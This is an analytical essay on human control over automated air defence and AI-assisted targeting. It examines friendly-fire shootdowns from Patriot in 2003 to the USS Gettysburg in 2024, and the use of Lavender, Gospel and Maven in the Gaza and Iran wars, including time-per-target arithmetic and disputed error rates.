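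Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is more concerned with the definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. They disagree partly because the directive classifies a weapon by its intended use, so two identical launchers can fall into different categories if one unit plans to approve every shot and the other does not.

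Congress may itself define the disputed phrase. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Before 2003, the Army had evidence of Patriot's misclassifications but did not share it with the crews, so a shared record could help if someone is required to act on it.

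The Senate draft adds information and a working control to the idea of judgement. It is less clear how it would give an operator enough time or the freedom to refuse an order. It also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. In the summer of 2026, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

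### Treaty talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular arms. Many want a new treaty that requires "meaningful human control", a term the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

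Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. The parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

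The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was also unimpressed. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, but even that many states have little influence under the consensus rule.

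Even a binding treaty might not address the problem that Patriot exposed. United Nations guidance describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to those weapons would not cover a semi-automatic battery whose operator approves every shot without any basis for refusing one. To cover it, the treaty would have to set conditions for the approval itself, as Bode and Watts advocate.

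### What a survey of 28 systems can prove

Bode and Watts's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers the automated features of 28 systems from around the world, ranging from close-range ship guns to ballistic missile defences such as Israel's Arrow. Bode and Watts then examined four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Patriot and the loss of Flight 655, they studied the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in Iran in 2020.

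Bode and Watts argue that for human control to be meaningful, operators must understand the situation and the system, including its known weaknesses, and must be able to scrutinise its choices and abort. They want international law to forbid weapons that make these conditions impossible to meet. They admit that even stringent training will not always be enough.

More broadly, they argue that as armed forces gave machines more tasks, people came to accept a supervisor with little real influence as normal. This standard grew out of everyday practice, without being announced, in at least 89 armed forces that use air defence systems. Diplomats now risk writing "meaningful human control" into law while their own militaries work to a lower standard.

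The catalogue is good evidence that automation in air defence is widespread, but much weaker evidence about what crews do, because the same Patriot battery can wait for an operator's approval or fire without it. Showing that control has declined would also require a comparable record of how much control earlier crews had. In 1958, SAGE's operators already worked from tracks that a computer had selected and sorted.

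The four failures help explain how human control can break down, but not how often it does. Suppose that crews see 100 doubtful tracks, correctly reject 96 and shoot down four friendly aircraft. Someone who investigates only the four shootdowns will find no case in which a person caught the error, although crews caught 96 of the 100. The failures also differ in kind. On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but the crew believed a person who reported the wrong one.

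An unspoken standard is hard to prove or disprove, but some evidence supports the idea. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences from its senior review, which suggests that the Pentagon regards that degree of human involvement as ordinary. But the Air Force tightened control over Patriot after 2003, and the Army began teaching crews to doubt the system. Bode and Watts acknowledge such tactical changes but say the changes led to no deeper reassessment of automation. That is fair, but the changes still show that practice has not moved only in one direction.

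### Organisations, software buying and blame

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* looks for the cause in the armed services themselves. Comparing Patriot with Aegis, it argues that the Army taught its crews to trust the machine, while the Navy, with similar automation, kept more of the responsibility with its officers. Hawley has a related explanation. He says Patriot units have never met the standard of places such as carrier flight decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, where people stay wary and notice small errors before they grow.

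Differences between the services are hard to separate from differences in their equipment. An Aegis commander can set different levels of automation for different threats, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing. Navy officers may supervise better partly because their system gives them more to adjust. The Navy's approach did not prevent the shootdown of Flight 655, though the ship's crew did not err by trusting the computer too much.

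Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* goes back further, to how the Pentagon buys software. In Ding's view, theories about complex technology or good organisations start too late, after a system is in use. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage. Established contractors have little reason to let soldiers try the software earlier, because they could lose business if the process were more open.

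Ding tests the theory on Patriot, the Vincennes, the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker in 2017, and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, where software that developers had improved in repeated short rounds did well. However, the American military has bought most of its software the slow way, so most accidents would involve such software whether or not the buying process caused them. One successful airlift is also weak evidence about identifying aircraft in combat. Still, the theory explains why a crew can inherit a problem that vigilance cannot remove, and its remedy of letting operators try early versions would be useful even if the theory were only partly right.

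Investigators often look first at the crew. The Navy initially blamed the John McCain's sailors, ten of whom had died, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator nearest an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

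The reprimand that an Army board proposed for the tactical director in 2003 partly fits this pattern, because it blamed the director for failing to stop missiles that were seconds from impact. But the Army ultimately punished nobody, so the blame did not stay with the operator, and the director did have real power over the outcome before the launch. Elish's idea helps us ask whether blame matches control, but it doesn't explain why an accident happened, and it should not excuse every operator involved in one.

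### When a person in the loop makes things worse

Most of these proposals assume that a person improves the result. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that this is an empirical question and that the assumption will sometimes be false. If a ship's defence works better without a person approving each shot, requiring that approval is hard to justify on grounds of safety.

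An example with invented error rates shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer stops half of all mistaken shots but also blocks one correct shot in ten, through doubt or delay. In a war like that of 2003, with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles in the queue, the reviewer would save one aircraft and let through about one missile. If the enemy fired 1,000 missiles, the same reviewer would still save one aircraft but let through 100 missiles. The value of this review depends on the kind of war and on what the missiles would hit, so a rule that always requires it will sometimes lead to more deaths.

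Davidovic also thinks that testing can weaken human control. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, who might reject a correct target whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside it. If the developers remove the distracting image, operators agree with the machine more often and the system scores better. After enough changes of this kind, the display may mainly make it easy for operators to approve the machine's choices.

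This danger depends on what the tests contain. Developers will reward agreement if the machine is nearly always right in them, but a display that encourages agreement will score badly if testers include many cases in which the machine is wrong. Removing a misleading image may then help operators notice the errors that matter.

Davidovic's most contested argument compares two operators. One attacks a person who carries a rocket launcher, wears an enemy uniform and approaches a base. The other tells a machine to attack anyone who fits that description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between them, provided that the information is equally good. In practice that condition is hard to meet. The Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile, written long before the Tornado took off, also fitted the Tornado.

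Hawley accepts that people can get in the way during a mass missile attack but does not conclude that machines should fight alone. Current automation still needs human help in unusual situations, and people who mostly watch are poorly prepared to give it. He calls this the "dangerous middle ground" and expects air defence to remain there for the foreseeable future.

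## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and mistakes made under manual control

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at U.S. Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. All four people aboard the jets survived.

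The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, but its crew made a different kind of mistake. In 1988, the Vincennes crew overlooked the airliner's correct altitude, which was in their computers. The Gettysburg's console operators didn't know in 2024 that the equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was failing.

The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025. The report is 152 pages long, according to Air Force Times, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the public version as heavily redacted.

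### Seven days together out of 45

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group, the warships that sail with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. To do that safely, its crew needed to know which of the carrier's aircraft were flying and when they would return. But the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

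The ships had not trained together much before that either. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators that the group had rushed through a list of tasks and never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

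The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Yemen, which the Gettysburg had not helped plan. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. The watch team in the cruiser's combat information centre did not understand the timing of the strike or how the aircraft would return.

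### The night of the strikes

Air Force Times puts the two launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. on 21 December, apparently in Zulu time (UTC). That would be about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen, which matches the Navy's date. TWZ puts the first launch shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which roughly agrees if the ships were keeping Egyptian time, an hour behind Yemen. If they were keeping Yemen's time, one account is off by about half an hour. The times below follow Air Force Times.

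The strikes began at around 5 p.m. About an hour later the ship lost Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share information. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each aircraft on the network automatically broadcasts its position and identity, so a friendly jet can appear on a ship's screen without anyone speaking. The link came back shortly after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the launches, so this outage alone cannot explain the shootdown. But investigators found that the link had been unreliable for weeks.

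The Houthis hit back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a U.S. official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders then assigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's commander, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern.

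When the defending jets received orders to return to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar aircraft overhead had a fault in its own radar, and the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the watch team took them for cruise missiles.

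The first jet was a tanker carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. A minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which the tanker had recently refuelled. That pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

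At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the command watch, gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people also called for a cease-fire and that others ignored or didn't hear them.

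Only the first minute or so of that delay mattered for the second missile, because the launches were about a minute apart. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch. The other four minutes mainly exposed the third aircraft to danger. Investigators also thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That was his duty, but he had only about a minute to recognise the mistake and get an order through.

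### What a missing reply meant

Crew members described several intermittent IFF faults to investigators. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted military mode) failed to appear, and sometimes the system didn't match a reply with the track that other ships and aircraft were sharing. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had already found "significant degradation" in the system the ship used to work with other units.

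The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction. According to TWZ, nobody had properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command.

A complete IFF failure that everyone knew about would probably have been safer than an intermittent one. If the crew know that IFF is dead, they know that a missing reply is not evidence either way, and they have to identify the aircraft by other means. With an intermittent fault, the screen can look normal and label some friendly aircraft correctly, so the crew may treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

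Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that, judging by everything else, a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile. The enemy missile never sends a friendly reply. If *r* is the share of friendly replies that reach the screen, the chance that a silent track is friendly is:

(1 − *r*) ÷ (2 − *r*)

The last column of the table adds Link 16 as another source with the same reliability, and assumes that the two systems fail independently.

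| Friendly signals that reach the screen | Chance of a friend if IFF is silent | Chance if IFF and Link 16 are both silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

A crew who think the top row applies will see two silent systems and feel almost certain that the track is hostile. If the middle row applies instead, one such track in five is a friendly jet. The crew cannot tell which row applies from the silent track itself. They have to learn it from earlier checks or from a colleague, and at a change of watch the colleague who knows may be leaving.

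Captain Hodges therefore had the right to decide and a working control, but he could not judge how reliable his evidence was. The investigators wrote that the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense similarly reports that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The computer failed to identify a friendly aircraft, and the crew's mistake resembles the error of omission in Skitka's experiments, in which people missed events because the computer had not announced them.

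### A wrong decision on a faulty ship

Investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him recover it, and that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his choices.

Hindsight could have influenced this verdict, as Hawley thought it influenced the reprimand proposed after a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. But some of the evidence against the captain's decision existed that night. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The lawyer also noticed the friendly tracks at 11:25, the same minute that the first missile launched, so some of the correct information was already on a screen in the strike group.

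Investigators wrote that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That is a good reason to blame the group, but weaker grounds for blaming the captain, who could not use information that stayed on another ship. Somebody had to pass it to him and, if necessary, insist. The Navy calls this "forceful backup", and investigators found too little of it on the cruiser, where fatigue may have made it harder.

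The captain was also responsible for his ship's condition. The faults had recurred for weeks, and investigators held that he could have understood and allowed for them. That judgment is reasonable for the IFF system's unreliability, which his own crew had seen, but less so for the short training period and the strike plan.

The captain could not have corrected the software either. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis, and had also started 15 training initiatives. The Aegis spending covered more than the faults on the Gettysburg, so it does not measure how much software contributed to the accident. It does show that replacing one captain would have left other crews with similar equipment problems.

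U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little forceful backup and a lack of cohesion as the three contributing causes. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, then describes the faulty IFF and radar a few paragraphs later. The summary is accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only the summary would conclude that the equipment had worked.

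Some senior officers accepted a share of the blame. Vice Admiral George Wikoff wrote that, as fleet commander, he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not said whether it punished him.

### Helicopters that two pilots saw with their own eyes

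A shootdown over northern Iraq is strong evidence that automation is not the main reason for such mistakes, because the people involved found and identified their targets largely by themselves.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots were not under attack and had time to fly past the helicopters and look. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman radioed that he could see two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

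Electronic identification had not corrected the fighter pilots' mistake. The Army crews were using an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone, and the fighters got at most a brief friendly reply to an encrypted challenge. The crew of an E-3 radar aircraft, who were supposed to control the airspace, had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighter pilots.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who wrote a book about the case, called the underlying process "practical drift". Each unit gradually adapts the rules to its daily work until its habits no longer fit those of other units. The Army helicopters, for example, had become used to entering the zone before the fighters had checked it, although written orders required the fighters to go first. The Gettysburg and the Truman had a similar mismatch, but theirs arose because they had spent too little time together to develop many shared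 habits.

### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation.

According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their Tor missile launcher and failed to realign it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. He received no answer and fired without the approval his orders required.

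Canada and Ukraine, which both lost many citizens or residents, criticised Iran's account as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but blamed senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

Bode and Watts count Flight 752 as a failure of automated air defence, with some justification, because the Tor can find and track targets automatically. But in the Iranian account, people made the decisive errors in manual steps, when they misaligned the launcher and when one of them fired without permission. The engagement was still partly automated, because the display gave the operator a precise bearing that he didn't know was badly wrong. He was in much the same position as the Gettysburg's watch team, with one faulty sensor instead of several.

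Flight 752 also shows the limits of requiring a superior's approval to fire. The rule might have saved the airliner if the operator had waited, but he was physically able to fire without permission. When a message failed, he had to choose between breaking the rule and, as he saw it, letting a missile through.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the command that runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground.

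*The Wall Street Journal* then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites unnamed sources who say one jet may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ adds that the damage to one F-15E is consistent with a shot from another aircraft.

The report of a Kuwaiti fighter is plausible, but officials had not confirmed it when those articles appeared, and later sources do not settle it. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) described data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, that lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the jets were lost to friendly fire but does not establish who fired.

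If a fighter pilot did fire all three missiles, the pilot probably made each decision to fire, with less automation than a Patriot or Aegis crew would have. According to The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles!*, the jets went down within 15 minutes. That may have been enough time for somebody to notice the first mistake, but the public accounts don't explain what the pilot saw or whether anyone tried to intervene. The pilot would also have had reason to expect enemy aircraft. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian attack aircraft that same week.

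### Causes that automation adds and causes that it doesn't

Friendly-fire mistakes can happen with little automation. The F-15 pilots of 1994 could see the helicopters and still misidentified them. In that case, on the Gettysburg and probably in Iran, someone else had information that could have prevented the attack. The E-3 crew had tracked the helicopters, the strike group's staff had friendly tracks, and air traffic controllers in Tehran knew about the airliner. Removing the computers would not have given that information to the person about to fire.

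Crews who expect an attack are more likely to see an innocent aircraft as a threat, as the crew that shot down Flight 655 did. This expectation also contributed to the shootdowns in the Red Sea and Tehran, and probably to the one in Kuwait. It mattered much less in northern Iraq, so it is a common cause but not a necessary one.

Automation adds another problem when software combines several sources into a single label, because an operator who sees "unknown" may not be able to tell whether the aircraft failed to reply, the ship failed to receive the reply, or the computer failed to attach the reply to the right track. The F-15 pilots could at least have known how clearly they had seen the aircraft, but the Gettysburg's watch team had no comparable sense of how well their IFF was working.

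Software can also repeat one error across a fleet, whereas a pilot who mistakes a Black Hawk for a Hind makes that mistake in one cockpit. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy found that the IFF fault extended well beyond the Gettysburg. Any of those ships' crews might have encountered a similar gap in identification, probably without knowing that another crew had already seen it.

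But the same technology could have prevented some of these losses. A working Link 16 would have let the two F/A-18s identify themselves without a radio call. The Black Hawks in 1994 had no comparable system, and automatic position reports might well have saved them. A software fix can also be installed on many ships, while teaching thousands of people to recognise a helicopter takes much longer and has to be repeated. Automation removes some opportunities for error and adds others, and there are too few accidents here to tell which effect is larger.

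### Missing denominators

Calculating an error rate from these accidents, or from the four that Bode and Watts examined, would require a count of the friendly and civilian aircraft that crews correctly left alone. Armed forces rarely publish such figures and may not collect them. It would also be hard to define what counts as a decision not to fire. An operator who looks at an airliner for two seconds and moves on has decided correctly, but probably hasn't recorded the decision.

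The apparent error rate depends heavily on the denominator. On the night of the shootdown, the Truman's group reportedly destroyed four enemy weapons and one of its own jets, so one in five of the objects it hit was friendly. By then, according to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and one jet is less than half of one per cent of that number. Estimating the chance that a ship will fire on a friendly aircraft that comes near it would require the number of friendly flights near all the ships, which neither figure uses.

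The number of errors is uncertain too. If one Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three F-15Es because of one mistaken belief, a comparison could count one error or three. The number of deaths would be an even worse guide to human judgement, because the F/A-18 and F-15E crews, unlike the passengers on Flight 752, had ejection seats.

Crews also tend to rely on automation most when many missiles may arrive quickly, which is when people would struggle without it. Even if highly automated crews had more friendly-fire incidents per engagement, the harder situations they faced might explain the difference.

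Some recent cases cannot yet be placed in either group. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command is still investigating and has not explained how the mistake happened. The Pentagon has announced that it will use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

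Near misses are the easiest errors to leave out of the record. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but the missiles failed to reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A list of aircraft losses would omit this error. CENTCOM's first statement on the Gettysburg likewise mentioned the jet the cruiser shot down but not the one its second missile narrowly missed.

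## AI-generated targets and human approval, 2023 to 2026

Software that proposes bombing targets mostly deals with people and buildings that pose no immediate threat, unlike the apparent incoming attacks that air defence crews react to. Armed forces call this software decision support because it finds or ranks possible targets and a person formally approves each attack.

If a Patriot crew has 25 seconds to launch, the speeds of the bomber and of the crew's own missile set that limit, and no order can extend it. But a house or a naval base will usually still be there tomorrow, so commanders largely set the time for checking it when they decide how many targets to hit each day. A mobile rocket launcher may allow only minutes for a check. Targeting software can also keep adding names and buildings as long as it has data, even if the staff who check them cannot keep up.

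### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two such tools in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender holds information about people. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the IDF until January 2023, said publicly that the IDF had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel had produced 100 in a day. A former intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation called Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

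Most claims about Lavender come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and said staff were often only a "rubber stamp".

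The reported error rate comes from the same kind of source. According to officers quoted by Ynet, intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found 90 per cent of them correct, and the IDF then approved its extensive use. One officer recalled constant pressure to supply more targets.

If 90 per cent means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, also writes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Nobody has published how many people on the list the IDF attacked, so these figures do not show how many were killed. The 20-second check would have caught few of these mistakes, because a man Lavender had wrongly listed would pass it. A third reported system alerted the military when a listed person came home, so a strike on someone wrongly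 listed could also kill their family.

The IDF rejects this account. In an April 2024 reply to *The Guardian*, it denied using AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. Its longer statement, IDF (2024), which it updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. It also says that neither tool may be the only basis for choosing a target.

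Much of the dispute concerns the difference between rules and practice. An army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The IDF's statement gives no review times, error rates or number of suggestions that analysts rejected, so it does not show how well the rules worked. The evidence on the other side is also limited, because the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified (Fortune, 2024), and the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own work.

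The two sides also contradict each other on whether Lavender judges who is a militant. Calling it a database does not settle much, because, as UPI (2024) observed, Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, offer a different defence, arguing that the tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process and that more careful checks follow, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Later checks help if they re-examine who the target is. A lawyer or commander who only weighs the expected harm to bystanders will not discover that the target is a civilian.

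### Maven and the war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how the system combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one display. It can then detect and track possible targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system also helped choose the weapons in that war.

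The best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for CSET. About 20 people in an Army corps using Maven reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not measure how well the 20 people checked that output.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The algorithms have probably improved since, and these figures would not apply to a building that was already in a military database.

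During the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were civilians on their way home from an olive press, but the U.S. military rejected his claim. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven contributed to the strike by finding the vehicle, but a person judged it a threat and decided to attack.

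Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the U.S. military introduced Maven there in December 2017. This counts against the claim that AI made strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the targets or that it only displayed targets someone had already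 chosen.

Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, the Anthropic AI model used alongside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

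### How many seconds each target gets

The average time available for a human check follows from three numbers:

seconds per target = reviewers on duty × hours × 3,600 ÷ targets

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the staff numbers below are assumptions. The middle column uses the first day's pace, and the last column uses the first month's average of about 433 targets a day.

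| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 433 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 5.5 hours |

A team of 20 working two 12-hour shifts would have ten people on duty at a time, which allows 14 minutes of one person's work per target. If two people had to check each target separately, each would have seven minutes. A cell of 2,000 on the same shifts would have 24 hours of one person's work per target. Few members of either team would spend the whole shift reviewing, however, and planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war. The table therefore gives the time for a last check during the campaign, and advance work could have added much more.

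If the testimony is accurate, much of the time pressure was a choice, because Lavender's list was short enough to review more slowly. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 reported names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Twenty officers working ten-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about a month.

Commanders can have good reasons to hurry in the first hours of an air campaign, when they can surprise the enemy, and an enemy who survives those hours can move weapons or shoot back. These reasons apply less to a building that has stood in the same place for years. O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused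 the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170. According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

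Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the target was military. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its own investigation in late November.

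Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. They told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated data. According to the news aggregator Particle News, CNN reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, though it had been a school since at least 2016. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the targeting staff missed the note because their systems were not connected.

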